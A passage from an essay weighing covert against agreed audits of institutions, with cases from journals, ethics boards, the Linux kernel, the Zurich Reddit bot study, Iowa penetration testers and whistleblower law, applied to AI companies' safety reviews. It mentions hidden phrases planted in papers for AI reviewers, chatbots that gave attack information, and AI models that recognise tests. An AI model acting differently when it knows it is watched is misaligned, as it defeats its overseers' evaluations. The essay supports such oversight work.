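| Economists, large employers | No employer | Matched applications | 83,643 | Contact rates of 25.1% for white-sounding names and 23.0% for Black-sounding names | Discrimination concentrated in some firms | None reported |
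| Three writers, humanities and social science journals | No journal | Papers the writers thought worthless | 20 | Journals accepted 7 | Trust in invented data | Retractions |
| John Bohannon, open-access journals | No journal | One paper with visible errors | 304 | 157 accepted, 98 rejected | Little or no real review | A trade body expelled two members |
| GAO, ethics boards | No board | An unsafe study | 3 | 1 approved | Reliance on checks by others | One board closed, and HHS added disclaimers |
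| Inspector general, airports | Not the screeners | Testers with concealed items | 70 | 67 misses | Failures by staff and machines | Retraining and new procedures |
| Two academics, Linux | No maintainer | Flawed patches | 3 | Reviewers stopped all 3 | None in these trials | Developers later fixed unrelated honest mistakes |
| ICML, its reviewers | Organisers, then anyone who read about the method | Papers with hidden phrases | About 53,000 reviews | 795 flagged | Broken promises not to use AI | Penalties for reviewers |
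| State auditors, New York helpline | Not the operators | Test complaints | 12 | 3 reached the right agency | Misrouting | Promised, with no published retest |
| GAO, AI chatbots | No company during the tests | Invented customers | 4 | All 4 gave viable attack information | Safeguards that reacted too late | Companies report improvements |
| Former Meta director and researchers, Instagram | Not Meta | Test accounts | 47 tools | 30 rated red | Missing or easily avoided protections | One messaging fault apparently fixed |

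The success rates can't be used to rank the institutions, because the tests differed so much in difficulty. The number of trials mostly reflects how much work each one took. Another job application or hidden phrase takes very little work, while another fake medical study takes weeks. Linux is the only case in which reviewers stopped every flawed submission. This may be partly because testers who find that an institution works well have less to announce, so their results are less likely to be published.

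Many of the repairs corrected the embarrassing failure but not its cause. Retracting a fake paper, for example, doesn't help the journal spot the next one.

### Failures that an agreement hides

Agreeing on the tests in advance would have hidden many of these weaknesses. A company checks who outsiders are before giving them access, so it is hard for them to test whether staff verify strangers' claims, which all three ethics boards failed to do. A test complaint sent by arrangement goes straight to the person who arranged it. New York's enforcement agency could have handled a dozen such complaints perfectly while the helpline kept sending real ones elsewhere.

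An agreement also covers only the bodies that sign it, so it can miss gaps between bodies, like the one between HHS and the ethics boards. An AI company may rely on an evaluator's report, the evaluator on the company's description of its safeguards, and a regulator on both. An agreed test can trace a false claim through all three only if they all take part.

Ordinary inattention is hard to observe in an agreed test because people who know they are being tested have a reason to concentrate. The same is true of the know-do gap among doctors, which is the difference between what they know they should do and what they do. People in an agreed test may also be given a clear description of the problem, whereas on a normal day a reviewer first has to notice that there is one.

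Neither an unannounced check nor an agreed one automatically shows whether anyone acts on the findings. The TSA's covert testers found serious weaknesses that went years without being formally resolved. To test the response, an overseer could submit a realistic warning and follow it until someone makes a decision, or repeat the original test without notice once the institution says it has fixed the problem. The overseer could also check the record of repairs openly, which takes less work.

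### What agreed tests do better

A covert tester usually learns that something failed but not why. GAO, for example, could not tell whether the chatbot companies had deleted its conversations on purpose. Assessors with agreed access can inspect the system, interview the people who run it and compare both with the documents. GovAI reports that METR described one weakness it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research asked how the company had put together the data they were reading, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they found limitations in the first, neither of which an undercover customer could do.

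Agreed access also allows controlled comparisons. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards. If both versions refuse a dangerous request, the safeguards may have contributed nothing to the refusal. Normally only the developer can supply the version without safeguards, so testers can hardly run this comparison without the developer's consent.

Dangerous findings are also easier to contain when the company has agreed to the test. GovAI recommends company-managed laptops, logged access and limits on what assessors take off site. The company can then fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. A covert tester has to store the same information alone, decide whom to tell, and persuade the company that the finding is real.

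Agreed tests are also easier to repeat because they don't depend on secrecy. The same team can run the same test on each new model and after each repair. Unannounced tests become less of a surprise when they are repeated. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* describes hospital staff who recognised an observer and warned colleagues to wash their hands. Students serving as covert observers went unnoticed for about a month.

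*SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, guidance from American infection-control specialists, advises hospitals to have observers openly check technique and correct mistakes on the spot, but not to use open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care. An AI company could likewise use announced exercises to train its safety reviewers and find out why they make mistakes, and unannounced seeded flaws to estimate how often they make them.

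In practice, agreed AI testing often doesn't fully deliver these advantages. Participants in CSET's workshop said there were no established best practices for red-teaming, which makes results hard to compare. Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, often through a single connection with usage limits that they share with other testers.

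AI models can also recognise tests. Chan told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave outside the test. The company's consent doesn't solve this problem, but the company and the evaluator can still agree on every detail of a test that the model can't tell from ordinary work.

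## When covert testing is legitimate

Covert testers deceive people to different degrees. An employee who gives her colleagues a false safety report needs a better reason and more precautions than an inspector who hides only the date of a visit, because her colleagues may act on the report.

### Arguments about deceiving reviewers

Reviewers accept that others will judge their work, but this doesn't mean they agree to let colleagues lie to them. An employer can largely meet this objection by allowing for such tests in its terms of employment, as with test phishing emails, but most volunteers haven't accepted such terms.

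Fake cases also take reviewers' time away from real ones. This does the most harm when reviewers are overworked, which is also when a test is most likely to find something.

The damage to trust can outlast the test, as it did when the Linux kernel's maintainers began rejecting honest patches from the University of Minnesota. A worse risk in safety work is that a reviewer who sees an alarming result will assume it is probably another test and not report it. Anyone who plants false cases therefore needs a firm rule that staff treat every case as real, and should plant few enough that staff keep taking the rule seriously.

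A covert test can also put the blame on whoever was on duty. If a tired reviewer misses a flaw at the end of a twelve-hour shift, the useful finding is about the long shift. Penalties may even affect people who did nothing wrong, as happened when ICML rejected the papers of reviewers' co-authors.

On the other side, the people a review protects have not consented to a bad one. Coast IRB complained that its own government had deceived it, but patients, who had no way to check its work, would have borne the risk of its careless approval. The same is true of people who could be harmed by an AI model that a company's safety committee approved without reading the results. This argument is strongest for paid reviewers with power over strangers' safety, and much weaker for a volunteer whose mistakes do little harm.

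Testers also argue that they could not have learned the truth any other way. This is often false, so they have to show it for each test. New York's auditors, for example, openly repeated the city's reviews and found violations the city had missed. A covert test is hard to replace only when testers need to learn how people treat a case they believe is real.

I think the case for deception is stronger than the case against it when many people rely on a review and no open method can show how well it works. That means someone should run the test, but it doesn't give any particular employee or researcher the right to do so.

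### Consent under the US research rules

American universities decide such questions under the *Common Rule*, a set of regulations that covers research on human subjects conducted or funded by most federal agencies. Researchers normally need each subject's informed consent. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB may waive or alter that requirement if it finds that:

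1. the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a form that hides people's identities;
4. the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

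The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that these criteria also govern deception. Its IRB must agree that the deception is necessary, and it may waive the debriefing if telling participants about the deception would cause an unreasonable risk of harm.

Covert tests usually meet the second condition, since asking people beforehand would spoil the result. The first condition is harder to meet. A reviewer whose employer learns that she approved a dangerous study could lose her job, a risk most people don't face in daily life. Testers can reduce that risk by not recording who made each decision, which also helps meet the third condition.

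The rules separately exempt brief, harmless experiments on the behaviour of adults. If the experiment involves deception, the subjects must agree in advance that researchers may mislead them, so a test of unsuspecting reviewers can't qualify. The proposal to recruit willing Linux maintainers and send them sabotaged code at a time they don't know in advance might qualify, provided the code could do no harm.

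### Studying an institution or its staff

These conditions apply only if the research has human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with that person. If a researcher asks a receptionist how many beds a hospital has, the answer is about the hospital, not the receptionist.

A journal's decision letter is more ambiguous, because it is an official act of the journal but also records an editor's judgement. This helps to explain why Portland State's board treated the editors who received fake papers as human subjects, while Minnesota's board decided that the Linux study involved no human subjects.

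How a tester uses the answers helps show whether the test studies an institution or the people in it. The economists who sent matched applications to large employers counted replies by company and had no interest in which recruiter sent them. If a tester counts how many flaws each reviewer missed, or quotes a reviewer's comments to show how foolish they are, the study is at least partly about people. In a small institution, testing the institution can't be separated from testing its people. For example, if one maintainer decides what enters part of the kernel, any finding about how that part is reviewed also concerns the maintainer.

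The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on human subjects, would not cover most AI companies' tests of their own reviewers. The company pays for the test itself and runs it to improve its own process, while the rule defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. The reviewers' protection then depends on their contracts and the company's policies.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

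In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly tested whether AI could change users' minds. Their bots posted more than a thousand comments over several months. Some of the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

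The study had been through ethics review. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post that a faculty committee had considered the project the year before (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee warned the researchers the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Because the researchers could ignore the committee, its review could not authorize the test, and nobody who ran the forum or the website had agreed to it either.

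The researchers had a serious purpose, because people who want to manipulate public debate can use the same bots. They also had a reason for secrecy, because users who knew about the experiment would have argued differently. But the main justification for covertly testing a safety reviewer is that the reviewer screens things on the public's behalf, and forum users don't. They came to discuss their opinions honestly, sometimes on painful subjects, and a false story of sexual assault could distress a real survivor. The researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed to talk to a mixture of people and bots. That would have been less realistic, but it would have measured persuasion without lying to strangers about a trauma.

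There was also no good way to stop the harm. Once a user had confided in a bot, nobody could undo the conversation the way a maintainer can delete a flawed patch before it reaches anyone's computer. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators then told the users.

The university at first stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The users were therefore deceived for a study whose results were never published in the normal way.

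*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025) called the Zurich team's Reddit experiment unethical but defended the need for independent experiments on technology companies. These positions are consistent, because the team could have tested Reddit's safeguards while deceiving hardly anyone. It could have posted a few harmless, clearly labelled test messages from suspicious accounts and checked whether Reddit detected them.

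### Fake accounts and computer crime

A test can have ethical approval and still be illegal. Many online tests need fake accounts, which most websites forbid in their terms of service. For years American researchers feared that breaking those terms might also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

A group of academics who wanted to test employment websites for race and sex discrimination using fictitious users challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought that the Act did prohibit their fake accounts, and let that part of their constitutional challenge proceed. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the court held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. That ruling favored the researchers, but the court dismissed the case as moot, and the ACLU of DC's case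 page, *Sandvig v. Barr*, cautions that the ruling was one judge's opinion.

The Supreme Court took up the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The request was an FBI sting. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorised access by using the database for a forbidden purpose. Six justices disagreed, as Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*. They compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who may enter a part of a computer does not break this provision by entering it for a bad reason.

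The ruling makes prosecution less likely for an employee who uploads a misleading report to a system she normally uses. It would not help her if she borrowed a colleague's password to do it. The ruling leaves some cases in between unsettled. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not say how a wrongdoer must get around a restriction on access. The Court left open whether a written policy is enough to create such a restriction or whether that takes a technical barrier.

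Even if a researcher isn't prosecuted, a company can still suspend her account or sue her for breach of contract. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy does not bind private companies, and it concerns security flaws rather than problems such as biased answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Such a promise would cover a private group repeating GAO's test of chatbots, but not an employee who deceives the company's own safety committee, because she is testing people instead of a model.

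### Authorised testers in an Iowa jail

Even permission from a government body may not be enough. In 2019 Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computer systems and buildings. The two testers write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026) that the agreement covered physical tests at five locations, including the Dallas County Courthouse.

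Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn entered the courthouse at night in September 2019. Officers responded, checked their story and told them they could go. Then the county sheriff had them arrested. He said state officials had no right to authorise a break-in at a courthouse the county owned. Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possession of burglary tools.

Security Today reported in *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) that prosecutors had dropped all the charges early that year, and it blamed a miscommunication between the Judicial Branch and local police. The testers sued. In January 2026, more than six years after the test their client had ordered, the county and the former sheriff settled for $600,000, according to the testers' lawyer in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

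The state had authority over the courts but shared the building with a county that knew nothing about the test. Similarly, a false report used to test an AI company's safety review may reach a cloud provider, an outside evaluator or a regulator, none of which the company's board controls. Whoever approves a covert test has to find out which other organizations might respond to it, and either tell one trusted person at each or keep the test from reaching them.

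### What protects an employee

An employee who finds a real safety problem has better legal protection than she had two years ago, though the protection depends on where she works and what she reports.

| Law | Status | Whom it covers | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees in all industries | Suspected violations of law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier AI developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks, or breaches of the Act |
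| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed as of August 2026 | AI employees, plus contractors in the version proposed for a defence bill | Substantial and specific dangers, security vulnerabilities and breaches of federal law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Actual or potential breaches, including reasonable suspicions |

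SB 53 sets a high bar for reports of danger. The California Legislature's *California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A software engineer who finds a safety problem outside her job may not qualify. She can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, protects reports of suspected illegality to the government or to a superior. But that law won't help if the danger is legal.

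The federal bill would close much of this gap. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even when nobody has broken a law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). An employee could take such a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and a company that punished her might have to reinstate her with double back pay (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when two senators proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

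The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply the change. Amendments in force since 27 July have also postponed some of the Act's duties, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

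These laws all protect people who pass on information, but none mentions a right to create a false case to test how an institution responds.

### Finding evidence and creating it

In 2006, an English court considered the case of Michael Evans, who taught computing at Bolton School and believed that pupils could hack into its new network and reach confidential data. To demonstrate the weakness, he disabled some of the network's accounts from a pupil's computer (Barnett, 2006, *When is disclosure not disclosure*). The school gave him a formal warning. He resigned and argued that it had punished him for disclosing a security problem.

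Evans lost his appeal. In *Bolton School v Evans*, three judges held that the school had warned him for "irresponsible conduct" and not for telling it that the system was insecure. According to Brightmine's *Bolton School v Evans*, whistleblower protection does not extend to conduct "designed to demonstrate that the belief in the wrongdoing is reasonable". Evans seems to have had some form of permission, since the judge who allowed his appeal to go ahead wrote in the Court of Appeal's *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) that he had tested the system "albeit with permission".

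The decision is harsh on Evans, who was right about the network and told his employer. But the opposite rule would let any employee break into a system and claim to be gathering evidence. Evans also had a legal alternative, since a whistleblower doesn't have to prove a reasonable belief. However, an employer can easily ignore a belief that hasn't been demonstrated.

American courts have been somewhat more flexible about employees who copy documents. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Co.* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to protect a man who had searched his supervisor's office after hours for evidence of discrimination. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court told judges to weigh several factors, including how an employee got the documents and what she did with them. It restored a verdict for an executive who had copied about 1,800 pages and given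 them to her lawyers. Because both employees copied documents that already existed, neither decision is much help to someone who writes a false one.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets the limits more explicitly. A whistleblower isn't liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Other acts that were "not necessary for revealing a breach" remain subject to ordinary law. An employee who planted a flawed report could argue that the committee's approval was a real event and that she had no other way to expose it. Her employer would reply that she could have read the committee's earlier decisions.

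The Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information about breaches. An employee who invents a complaint to test the company's reporting channel could fall under that rule. She can test it more safely with a true complaint, even a minor one. The company must acknowledge the complaint within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment, so she can judge whether the channel works by whether the company meets those deadlines.

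An unauthorised test also makes retaliation harder to prove. Under the Directive, once a whistleblower shows she made a report and then suffered for it, the employer has to prove it had a good reason for its action. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. If an employee has deceived a safety committee as part of a test, her employer can cite the deception as its reason, and she can't deny it.

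### Conditions for a covert test

The ethical arguments and the cases above suggest seven conditions:

1. Someone with authority over everything the test will touch approves it in writing, and that person is not among those tested.
2. Records, interviews and announced tests can't answer the question.
3. The tester uses the fewest and shortest cases that can answer it, with flaws that independent specialists have confirmed.
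4. At least one person who knows about the test can stop it at any moment.
5. If everything goes wrong, nobody outside the test is in danger.
6. The tester promptly tells the people tested what happened and gives them a chance to reply.
7. The published results describe the system and do not name or punish individuals.

The fourth and fifth must be met in full when a mistake could injure someone. The second and third are matters of degree, and reasonable people will disagree about how many hours of a reviewer's time a result is worth.

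The first condition is the most open to dispute, because an institution that expects to fail can simply refuse. No careless journal would have authorised Bohannon's fake cancer paper. An outsider who can't get permission should at least need approval from an independent board with the power to refuse. The Zurich committee lacked that power. The condition should be stricter for employees, because they have duties to the institution and access that outsiders lack, and they can usually report what they have seen without inventing anything.

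The seventh allows an exception for serious misconduct. A tester who discovers that a reviewer takes bribes should not conceal it. But an ordinary mistake in a planted case should not end someone's career. Staff will cooperate more willingly with later tests if they have seen the employer keep that promise.

### One employee and one flawed report

Suppose Ruth works on the evaluation team of an AI company and suspects the committee that approves new models doesn't read the safety reports. She plans to submit a report on a real model that is due for release in two weeks. In the summary, she will write that the model passed a test, although the results table shows that it failed. If the committee approves the report, she will reveal the error before the launch.

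Ruth means well, and anyone who read both pages could see the error, but the plan still fails most of the conditions. Nobody has authorised it. Only Ruth can stop it, so if she suddenly fell ill, the model could be released based on a false summary. The model is real and may be dangerous. The committee is so small that everyone at the company would know whom she had caught.

A colleague could also copy Ruth's false summary into the company's public report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models, so the company might then have broken the law without knowing it. The Act makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect the company but would be unlikely to protect Ruth's job.

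All this would give her a single result. If the committee approved her report, the exact 95% confidence interval for the committee's miss rate would run from 2.5% to 100%.

She could learn more from reports that the committee has already seen. Suppose she is allowed to open the last thirty and finds three whose summaries contradict their own results. If the committee approved all three without comment, she gets an interval of 29% to 100% without deceiving anyone. She has to include reports that the committee sent back for correction, or she will count only its failures.

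This evidence also puts Ruth in a far better legal position. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company's framework promises a careful review, the three ignored contradictions give her some reason to believe the company has broken the Act. She could report that to a manager with authority to investigate or to the state's attorney general. The Act probably protects her because she is on the evaluation team. She would not have to show that any of the three models could cause a catastrophe.

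### The same test with approval

Old reports may not be enough, because the committee may have improved since they were written or too few of them may contain a clear error. In that case Ruth could ask the company's board, or an outside inspector with power over the review, to run a covert test of the committee.

| Condition | Ruth alone | Test approved by the board or an inspector |
|---|---|---|
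| Authority | None | Written approval from someone outside the committee |
| Need | She has not yet checked old reports | The approver checks whether records could answer the question |
| Least harm | One report, too few to measure anything | Enough reports to measure a rate, spread over a year |
| A way to stop | Ruth | Two people with the list of planted reports, and a block on release |
| No live danger | A real model close to launch | An invented or retired model |
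| Debriefing | Up to Ruth | Fixed in advance |
| Reporting | Everyone can guess who failed | Rates over many decisions, without names |

The block on release needs care because even a low failure rate adds up over many tests. Suppose the committee approves half of the flawed reports planted in the test, and the block fails to stop 2% of those. Each planted report then has a 1% chance of reaching a real decision or a public document. Over twenty reports, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A second, independent safeguard with the same failure rate cuts that to about 0.4%. The two are independent only if different people run them, so the company should not put the same manager in charge of both.

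Seeking approval for a covert test means more people know about it, and one of them may warn a friend on the committee. An invented model may also look suspicious to reviewers who know what the company is building. The board might insist that the test use flaws the committee is bound to catch, which is a reason to prefer an inspector.

The board may also refuse. It could have a good reason, such as a committee already struggling with urgent cases, or it might not want to know. Either way, its refusal doesn't give Ruth the authority she lacked. She can still take the three old reports to the attorney general and show them to any outside assessor the company has authorized to see such documents.
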